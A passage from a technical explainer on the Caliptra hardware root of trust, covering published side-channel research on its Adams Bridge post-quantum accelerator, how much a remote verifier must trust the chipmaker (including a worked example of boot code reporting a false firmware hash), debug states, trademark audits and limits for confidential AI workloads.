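The largest contributions from outside researchers concern Adams Bridge, the accelerator for quantum-resistant cryptography, whose circuits are as permanent as the ROM. In January 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* that they had recovered parts of a secret signing key by measuring the accelerator's power use.

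Researchers loaded the design onto an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to act as another circuit, and recorded its power use while it signed messages. For each possible value of a small piece of the key, they calculated how many bits would change in the circuit at one step. The correct value's predictions correlate best with the measurements. With 10,000 recordings, they recovered the targeted pieces with a 99.99% success rate. Comparable earlier attacks on other hardware needed 66,000 or more recordings.

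This attack requires physical access to the chip. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh also assume that the attacker can make the chip sign certificates for many different pieces of firmware. That would be harder on a finished chip, which boots only signed firmware, although Caliptra also signs reports on request.

They attacked a version from October 2024 that they describe as unprotected. The usual defence is *masking*, in which the circuit splits a secret *s* into two random parts:

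*s* = (*s*0 + *s*1) mod *q*

For ML-DSA, *q* is 8,380,417. The circuit works on each part separately, so its power use at any one point should not depend on *s*.

In *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, Saarinen (2025) examined version 1.0 of the accelerator, from May 2025. This version masked the multiplication that the earlier attack had targeted and the first stage of the inverse transform that follows, but not the rest. Saarinen simulated about 11,000 signatures and compared those made with a fixed key to those made with random keys. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 in this test indicates a leak, and the score reached 185 as the circuit unpacked the secret key. Saarinen did not recover a key and thought that doing so might be "tricky" because the circuit moves many bits at once.

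The accelerator's designers at Microsoft defend partial masking. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, by Bisheh-Niasar and a different Karabulut, puts the masked design's area overhead at six times and the delay in signing at 37%. The design relies on shuffling the order of the calculations for the later stages of the inverse transform. In the designers' own tests with a million recordings, the scores stayed within 4.5. The tests covered the multiplication and the inverse transform but not the unpacking of the key, so they don't contradict Saarinen's result.

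In *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) checked the newer design, which also supports ML-KEM, for places where the two parts of a secret meet. In one module, they found 363 suspect wires, proved 198 safe and left 165 for the designers to examine. They don't claim that an attacker could exploit any of the 165. The designers had already replied to this kind of analysis in *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026). According to Iskander and Kirah, who quote the reply, the designers "do not claim formal provability" for the masking and consider such tools too pessimistic.

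The designers also argue that an attacker on the unmasked stages would have to guess two 23-bit numbers at once, which gives 2^46 combinations for ML-DSA. In *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), Iskander and Kirah reply that other methods could need less work, and that the shuffling allows only 64 orders per stage. They did not recover a key from the accelerator, and they withdrew many of their earlier claims in the paper's third version. The safety margin is therefore uncertain, but nobody appears to have published a key recovery from the partly masked design.

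Firmware can sometimes make up for a hardware flaw. Saarinen found that Adams Bridge responded to certain malformed signatures with a result that firmware could mistake for approval. Caliptra's security team replied that it would document the extra check firmware needs. The project had already added that check to its own code in March 2025. Saarinen warned that an attacker might make the firmware skip the check by disturbing the chip's power supply, but had no suitable chip to test this on.

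## What the chipmaker still controls

Fixing errors in Caliptra's code helps a remote verifier only if the rest of the chip uses that code as intended. The verifier receives a signed report and a chain of certificates, and must decide whether they describe the machine that sent them. Different parties could get a false description accepted at different stages of the chip's life.

Whoever controls the certificate authority in the factory could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and sign an identity certificate for it. Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation* lists an emulator, a program that imitates Caliptra in software, among the project's public tools. Someone with a certified key could adapt the emulator to run on a machine without a Caliptra block and sign reports with any measurements they liked.

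When a chip starts in passive mode, the chipmaker's boot code could deceive the verifier, because Caliptra records whatever hashes it sends. In subsystem mode, Caliptra itself hashes the MCU's firmware. The people who wrote the MCU's ROM, hold the signing keys or designed the circuits could still deceive the verifier, as could anyone who takes over the MCU's firmware after Caliptra hashes it. During a live update, a malicious old version of Caliptra's firmware could falsify the measurements of other components, but it couldn't erase the record that it had run.

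An outsider would have to break into one of these positions. The chipmaker already occupies nearly all of them.

### Who holds each control

| Control | Passive mode | Subsystem mode | Owner's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity certificate authority | Chipmaker, or the customer for chips made to order | The same | Record each chip's LDevID on arrival and accept no other |
| Fuse contents | Chipmaker's factory burns most of them, and its boot code or circuits copy them into Caliptra | The same factory, but Caliptra can generate the secret seed, and dedicated circuits carry it | Burn field entropy, and check the key hashes in the certificates |
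| Scrambling key for the secret fuses | Chipmaker, unless the key comes from a PUF | The same | None after purchase |
| Firmware signing keys | Chipmaker, with a second signature from the owner | The same, and keys in Caliptra's package also authenticate the list of other firmware | Refuse to sign a release, or reject its hash |
| Boot code | Chipmaker | Chipmaker writes the MCU's ROM and firmware, and Caliptra checks the firmware | Compare hashes with a list, which works only if the hashes are true |
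| Debug and life-cycle signals | Chipmaker's circuits | The project's life-cycle controller, but the chipmaker decides what each debug level opens | Flags in the FMC's certificate |
| Hardware configuration pins | Chipmaker | Chipmaker | None from outside the chip |
| Random-number source | Chipmaker's noise source, or its own complete generator | Caliptra's generator, fed by the chipmaker's noise source | An independent test report, if there is one |
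| Physical layout | Chipmaker and its manufacturer | The same | Take sample chips apart |

The configuration pins are inputs that a designer permanently connects to 0 or 1. They give Caliptra the addresses of the blocks around it, such as the fuse controller. According to CHIPS Alliance, when Caliptra generates its own UDS seed, its ROM writes the seed to an address that the chipmaker set through these pins. A dishonest designer could choose an address in memory that another controller can read. If the chipmaker also knew the scrambling key, it could work out the UDS and all the chip's identity keys except those that depend on the owner's field entropy.

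In passive mode, a chipmaker can send Caliptra random numbers from its own generator. CHIPS Alliance recommends this only for early development and discourages it in production chips. Subsystem mode requires Caliptra's internal generator, but the chipmaker still supplies the physical noise source for it. If the chipmaker could predict the noise, it could predict the seed. Statistical tests wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the encrypted output of a simple counter looks random to anyone without the key.

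These are possibilities that the design leaves open, not reports of anything a chipmaker has done.

### A false hash with a valid signature

Suppose a GPU uses passive mode and should run power-management firmware G, whose hash is *g*. Its boot code instead loads a malicious version, M, whose hash is *m*. The deception works like this:

1. The boot code loads M into memory.
2. It sends *g* to Caliptra with the stash command.
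3. Caliptra computes PCR31 = SHA-384(0 || *g*).
4. The boot code starts M.
5. A verifier sends a nonce, and Caliptra signs the registers together with it.
6. The verifier replays the log, which lists *g*, and the result matches PCR31.

The signature is genuine, the certificates are valid and *g* is on the list of accepted versions. A GPU that was actually running G would produce the same register value, so the verifier cannot detect the problem from the report. Caliptra worked correctly in signing the hash it received, but it had no way to inspect the firmware.

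M may gain the use of G's signing key as well as a clean report. The DPE derives a component's signing key from the measurements that Caliptra has on record, so if the boot code also gives *g* to the DPE, M can sign with the key meant for G. A TPM on the motherboard that releases a disk-encryption key only to a chip that can sign with G's key will then release the disk-encryption key to M.

The chipmaker could write a boot ROM that falsifies measurements from the first instruction. An outsider can't rewrite the ROM but may be able to take over a later stage. If the outsider replaces that stage with other code, a ROM that measures correctly will report the replacement's hash, and the verifier can reject it. But if the outsider exploits a flaw in the genuine stage after the ROM has measured it, the report still contains an acceptable hash, and the outsider can falsify the measurements of everything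 that stage loads.

CHIPS Alliance includes this attack in its threat model. The threat table lists two routes: altering a measurement on its way to Caliptra, and having the SoC send a false one. It assigns both to an "expert", defined as someone with a developer's knowledge of the design, and leaves the mitigations column blank.

The cell was probably blank in the original table rather than emptied by a conversion error. It is also empty in another web edition of the specification from CHIPS Alliance, while neighbouring cells in both editions keep their numbered lists. The online text of version 2.0 from CHIPS Alliance can't confirm this because it has lost the numbered lists throughout the table.

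Chipmakers can make the first route harder. The CHIPS Alliance integration guides for versions 1.0 and 2.0 describe five settings that fix in the circuit which bus users may reach the mailbox. A compromised network controller that isn't a permitted user can't submit measurements under its own identity. The settings don't help if a permitted user submits false measurements.

### What subsystem mode removes

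In subsystem mode, Caliptra computes the hash of the MCU's firmware itself, so the MCU's ROM cannot send a false one. This greatly improves protection against outsiders, who now need a signature, a flaw in Caliptra or an attack on the hardware to replace that firmware.

The MCU's ROM still runs before Caliptra can check anything else, and Caliptra can't verify that the ROM has reported every setting and patch it applied. The project's reference ROM also sends a hash of itself, but a modified ROM could send the hash of the published version instead.

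The MCU may also be able to swap another controller's firmware image after Caliptra has hashed it. A chip could contain a controller that starts from its own ROM and never appears in the manifest. CHIPS Alliance leaves all logic outside the subsystem to the chipmaker and offers only recommendations for it.

The chipmaker can write malicious MCU firmware, sign it and put its true hash on the list of approved versions. Caliptra then measures the firmware correctly, the verifier finds the hash on the list, and the result is the same as in the GPU example. To catch this, someone other than the chipmaker has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the firmware with that hash. OCP SAFE reviews can provide some of this evidence if the chipmaker submits its MCU firmware for review.

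### Debug and life-cycle states

Caliptra learns from three signals whether debugging is open and which stage of life the chip has reached. CHIPS Alliance defines four of the eight combinations:

| Signals | State | Secrets in use | Flags in the FMC's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Blank chip, debugging open | Public debug values | Not configured, debug |
| 101 | Manufacturing, debugging locked | The chip's own | Not secure |
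| 111 | Production, debugging locked | The chip's own | None |
| 011 | Production, debugging open | Public debug values | Debug |

When someone unlocks a production chip, Caliptra's hardware erases its secrets before opening the debug port, and Caliptra switches to the public debug value.

The debug flag alone would be poor protection, because anyone who knows the public value can compute the same keys and sign a certificate without the flag. But they can't connect that certificate to the chipmaker's authority, which never certified those keys. NCC Group made this separation one of the test goals of its 2023 review.

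Locking the chip again requires a power cycle, though unlocking it doesn't. This requirement presumably keeps an engineer from leaving altered code in memory and then giving it access to the real keys. Caliptra also erases its secrets when the chip enters *scan mode*, a factory test that reads out the circuit's storage elements one bit at a time.

The specification is inconsistent about the four remaining combinations. Its definitions count every undefined state as insecure, which would require Caliptra to clear its secrets, but a note under the table of states treats the unused combinations as secure. A chipmaker has to read the RTL to find out what the hardware does.

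Caliptra depends on the three signals being accurate. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to enter an insecure state whenever the SoC enters a debug state, but in passive mode the chipmaker's circuits produce the signals. If a technician reads a GPU's memory through the GPU's own debug port while the signal to Caliptra stays at "locked", the FMC's certificate has no debug flag, and a customer's verifier accepts the machine.

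In subsystem mode, the project's life-cycle controller provides the life-cycle state, and Caliptra checks the engineer's permission. The table of contents of CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification for the subsystem also lists logic that masks debugging features in production chips. But the chipmaker may map the subsystem's debug levels to its own policies. At the same level, one company might let engineers read temperature sensors, while another might let them read all memory. The FMC's certificate has one debug flag and no field for the level, so the verifier can't tell from it what access the chipmaker allowed.

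The chipmaker also controls the end of a chip's life, when it must keep Caliptra from starting. For chips that need FIPS certification, it must provide a way to destroy the UDS seed and field entropy. Once these are destroyed, the chip must hold Caliptra in the unlocked state so that it can't pass as a normal production chip.

### What the Caliptra name requires

The project uses its trademark to limit what chipmakers can change. To call a 2.x subsystem Caliptra, a chipmaker must take these hardware blocks unchanged:

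- Caliptra Core 2.0
- the life-cycle controller
- the fuse controller
- the I3C interface with streaming boot
- the MCU
- the Manufacturer Control Interface

The subsystem must also supply the life-cycle state to the rest of the chip. Around these blocks, the chipmaker may add clock generators, more mailboxes, sensors for unusual voltages or temperatures, firewalls, and circuits that translate memory addresses.

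Some of these additions can affect security as much as changing the blocks would. For example, an address translator could give Caliptra one copy of an image to hash while a controller runs a different copy. An auditor who compared only the listed blocks with the public code would find no difference. The rule also leaves the chipmaker in control of the MCU's firmware, which is the reason for having an MCU.

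The committee of the four founding companies decides who may use the Caliptra name. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a notice for an online seminar, a product must pass a trademark audit before its maker can claim to use Caliptra. Many companies combine this audit with an OCP SAFE review. This brings in outside reviewers, but the four companies also decide on the licences for their own chips.

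The audit seems to cover some factory work. Thales' *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra* (2026), a sales document for the company's HSMs, quotes two rules from the project's evaluation checklist. One requires a certified source of randomness for the UDS seed and field entropy, and the other sets the format and key strength of the identity certificates. The project's provisioning guide is optional, so a chipmaker might have to prove that its random numbers are good without having to follow the recommended procedure for protecting them afterwards.

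The code's licence lets a chipmaker skip the audit and change any block if it doesn't want to use the Caliptra name. For a buyer, the right to use the name is therefore better evidence than a statement that a chip is "based on" the open-source code.

### What the specification leaves out

CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification does not cover physical countermeasures in the chip's layout, analog parts, integration of the manufacturer's own circuit designs, testing and initialization after manufacture, or certification. It also leaves out the security of factory operations and the design of the owner's certificate authority.

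Most of these exclusions have a good reason. A noise source or a fuse depends on the manufacturing process, so a design for one factory won't work in another. But the threat model relies on some of the excluded parts. Its table repeatedly lists "environmental monitoring and protection" as the defence against glitches in the chip's power or clock, including for the version counters, the debug signals and the identifiers of bus users. This monitoring needs analog sensors, which are among the parts that a chipmaker "may choose to add".

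The threat model also excludes anyone who removes the lid of the package, though it includes attackers who heat the chip, pour liquid nitrogen over it, or measure its radio emissions and power use. Even for the included attacks, CHIPS Alliance only strongly recommends countermeasures against glitching and power analysis. It argues that Caliptra is such a small part of a large SoC that only an extremely resourceful attacker could pick out its signals. This is plausible for a server CPU, but a small security chip has much less other activity to mask its signals.

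CHIPS Alliance doesn't require Caliptra to have its own FIPS certificate. Certification becomes relevant when Caliptra is part of a product that needs it, such as an encrypted link that relies on the chip's identity. A certificate for one company's chip therefore doesn't cover another company's chip, even if both use the same Caliptra code.

### From public code to a finished chip

Anyone can read Caliptra's RTL, but nobody can read it back out of a chip. With open-source software, a user can compile the code and compare the hash of the result with that of the program they received. A chip has no such hash. Between the RTL and the finished part, the design goes through roughly these steps:

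1. Software converts the RTL into a network of logic gates.
2. Engineers add circuits for factory testing.
3. They connect Caliptra to memory, fuses, a noise source and the rest of the SoC.
4. Software places the gates and routes the wires between them.
5. A manufacturer turns the layout into masks and prints the circuit onto silicon.
6. Another company may package and test the chips.

A mistake or a deliberate change at any step can produce a chip that differs from the public code. The owner sees the public code and the finished chip, but none of the files in between.

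Testing the finished chip does little to rule out a back door. The owner can confirm that the chip computes correct hashes, rejects bad signatures and issues certificates in the right format. But a back door could stay inactive through all these tests and respond only to a particular 32-byte nonce. The owner would have to try up to 2^256 values to be sure of finding it.

Caliptra can sign measurements of firmware, but this evidence can't show whether the circuits that compute the hashes and signatures have been changed. A changed circuit could produce the same output as an unchanged one.

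CHIPS Alliance's *CDC/RDC Constraint and Waiver Files* explains that the project can't publish the settings its engineers use for certain final checks, because they depend on proprietary design tools and their licences. Two of these checks look for signals that might arrive wrongly when they cross between parts of the circuit with different clocks or resets. A chipmaker that wants the files containing these settings has to sign a non-disclosure agreement with each consortium company that provides them. The files would help an outsider repeat the project's checks on the RTL, but they wouldn't show whether a particular chip was built from that RTL.

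An auditor with access to the chipmaker's files could get much closer to confirming that the chip matches the RTL. Design tools can test whether a network of gates is logically equivalent to the RTL, and whether a layout contains the same network. The auditor would then have to trust the manufacturer to print that layout, unless a laboratory checked by grinding a chip down layer by layer and photographing it with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so it provides direct evidence only about the sample.

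Even without any of this, public RTL lets outsiders find honest mistakes, which are probably more common than back doors, and gives auditors a fixed design to compare the chip against. With a proprietary block, the chip can also differ from the design, and outsiders can't read the design.

### Limits for confidential AI workloads

A company that rents a cloud GPU to run an AI model may want to hide the model and its users' prompts from the cloud provider. This requires protection for data in the GPU's memory and on the link to the CPU, isolation from other programs, and evidence that these protections are switched on, which is the only part Caliptra can contribute to.

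Caliptra handles the startup of systems and tasks, so the chipmaker's own circuits have to encrypt memory and links. The chipmaker's processors and firmware have to stop one customer's program from reading another's data. If these circuits contain a flaw, data can leak even while Caliptra reports the correct firmware hashes.

Caliptra can reveal some failures. CHIPS Alliance wants the root of trust to control and measure settings such as debug access that shows an operator a customer's unencrypted registers. A customer's verifier could then reject a GPU with this access open, provided the debug signals are accurate. Caliptra could also supply the identity used for an encrypted link between the CPU and the GPU, so that each chip can authenticate the other.

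Caliptra's startup measurements cover firmware and settings, but not which AI model the GPU runs. To record the model, other software would have to hash it and send Caliptra the result. The customer would have to trust that software for the same reason a verifier has to trust the boot code.

A chip may also sign its confidential-computing reports with a key other than Caliptra's. AMD and NVIDIA already have their own security processors and certificates for signing these reports, and adding Caliptra wouldn't automatically replace them. If a future GPU had both, Caliptra could measure the other processor's firmware, but the customer would still rely on that processor to keep its signing key safe and report the GPU's protections accurately. A buyer should therefore ask which key signs the report that customers receive.

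### Whether this much trust is acceptable

Anyone who uses a chip already trusts its maker. The maker designed the processor cores, which work on the customer's data unencrypted, and could hide a back door in them without changing Caliptra, which even a perfect root of trust would not prevent. So it is reasonable to judge Caliptra mainly by how well it protects honest chipmakers and their customers from everyone else.

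By that standard, the remaining trust in the chipmaker is easier to accept. The owner's signature limits the harm from a stolen signing key, field entropy limits the harm from a copied UDS, and subsystem mode makes it harder for outsiders to replace the MCU's firmware.

These measures also restrict the chipmaker. It can't install a special Caliptra release on one customer's servers if that customer has to sign the release first. Its certificate authority can't create a convincing imitation of a chip whose LDevID the owner has recorded. The chipmaker would have to decide on a hardware back door long before the chip reached a particular buyer, and the engineers involved would have to keep it secret. Because many companies share the code, an auditor also has a reference for what the block should look like.

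Chipmakers have their own reasons to keep the system trustworthy. CHIPS Alliance notes that they rely on the identity certificates when handling returns of faulty chips and offering confidential computing. If a chipmaker's reports turned out to be false, it would put both of these uses at risk, along with its sales to the few cloud companies that buy most of its server chips.

The case against trusting the chipmaker is that the safeguards aren't independent. Several checks protect a system well if different parties control them, but one company usually controls the certificate authority, the firmware signing keys, the boot ROM, the debug circuits and the chip layout, and also supplies the list of known-good measurements. A single intrusion, a small group of insiders or a secret government order could defeat several of these safeguards at once. Commercial incentives offer little protection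 against an order the company can't refuse or disclose, or a theft it hasn't noticed.

The safeguards don't cover the boot ROM or the circuits. An owner who signs a Caliptra release without building it from source may be approving a program that the chipmaker compiled. The recorded LDevID shows that the chip is the same one that arrived, but not whether it was already compromised. A cloud customer has less protection than the owner, with no signature to withhold and no record of the LDevID, and so has to trust both the chipmaker and the cloud company.

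How much Caliptra helps a verifier depends on whom the verifier wants protection from. It gives meaningful protection to a cloud company worried about stolen keys, tampering in transit and network attacks, and more in subsystem mode. It gives very little to a government that suspects a foreign chipmaker, because the chipmaker controls most of the evidence. That government would need its own inspectors in the design process and the factory, and its own laboratory to take chips apart.
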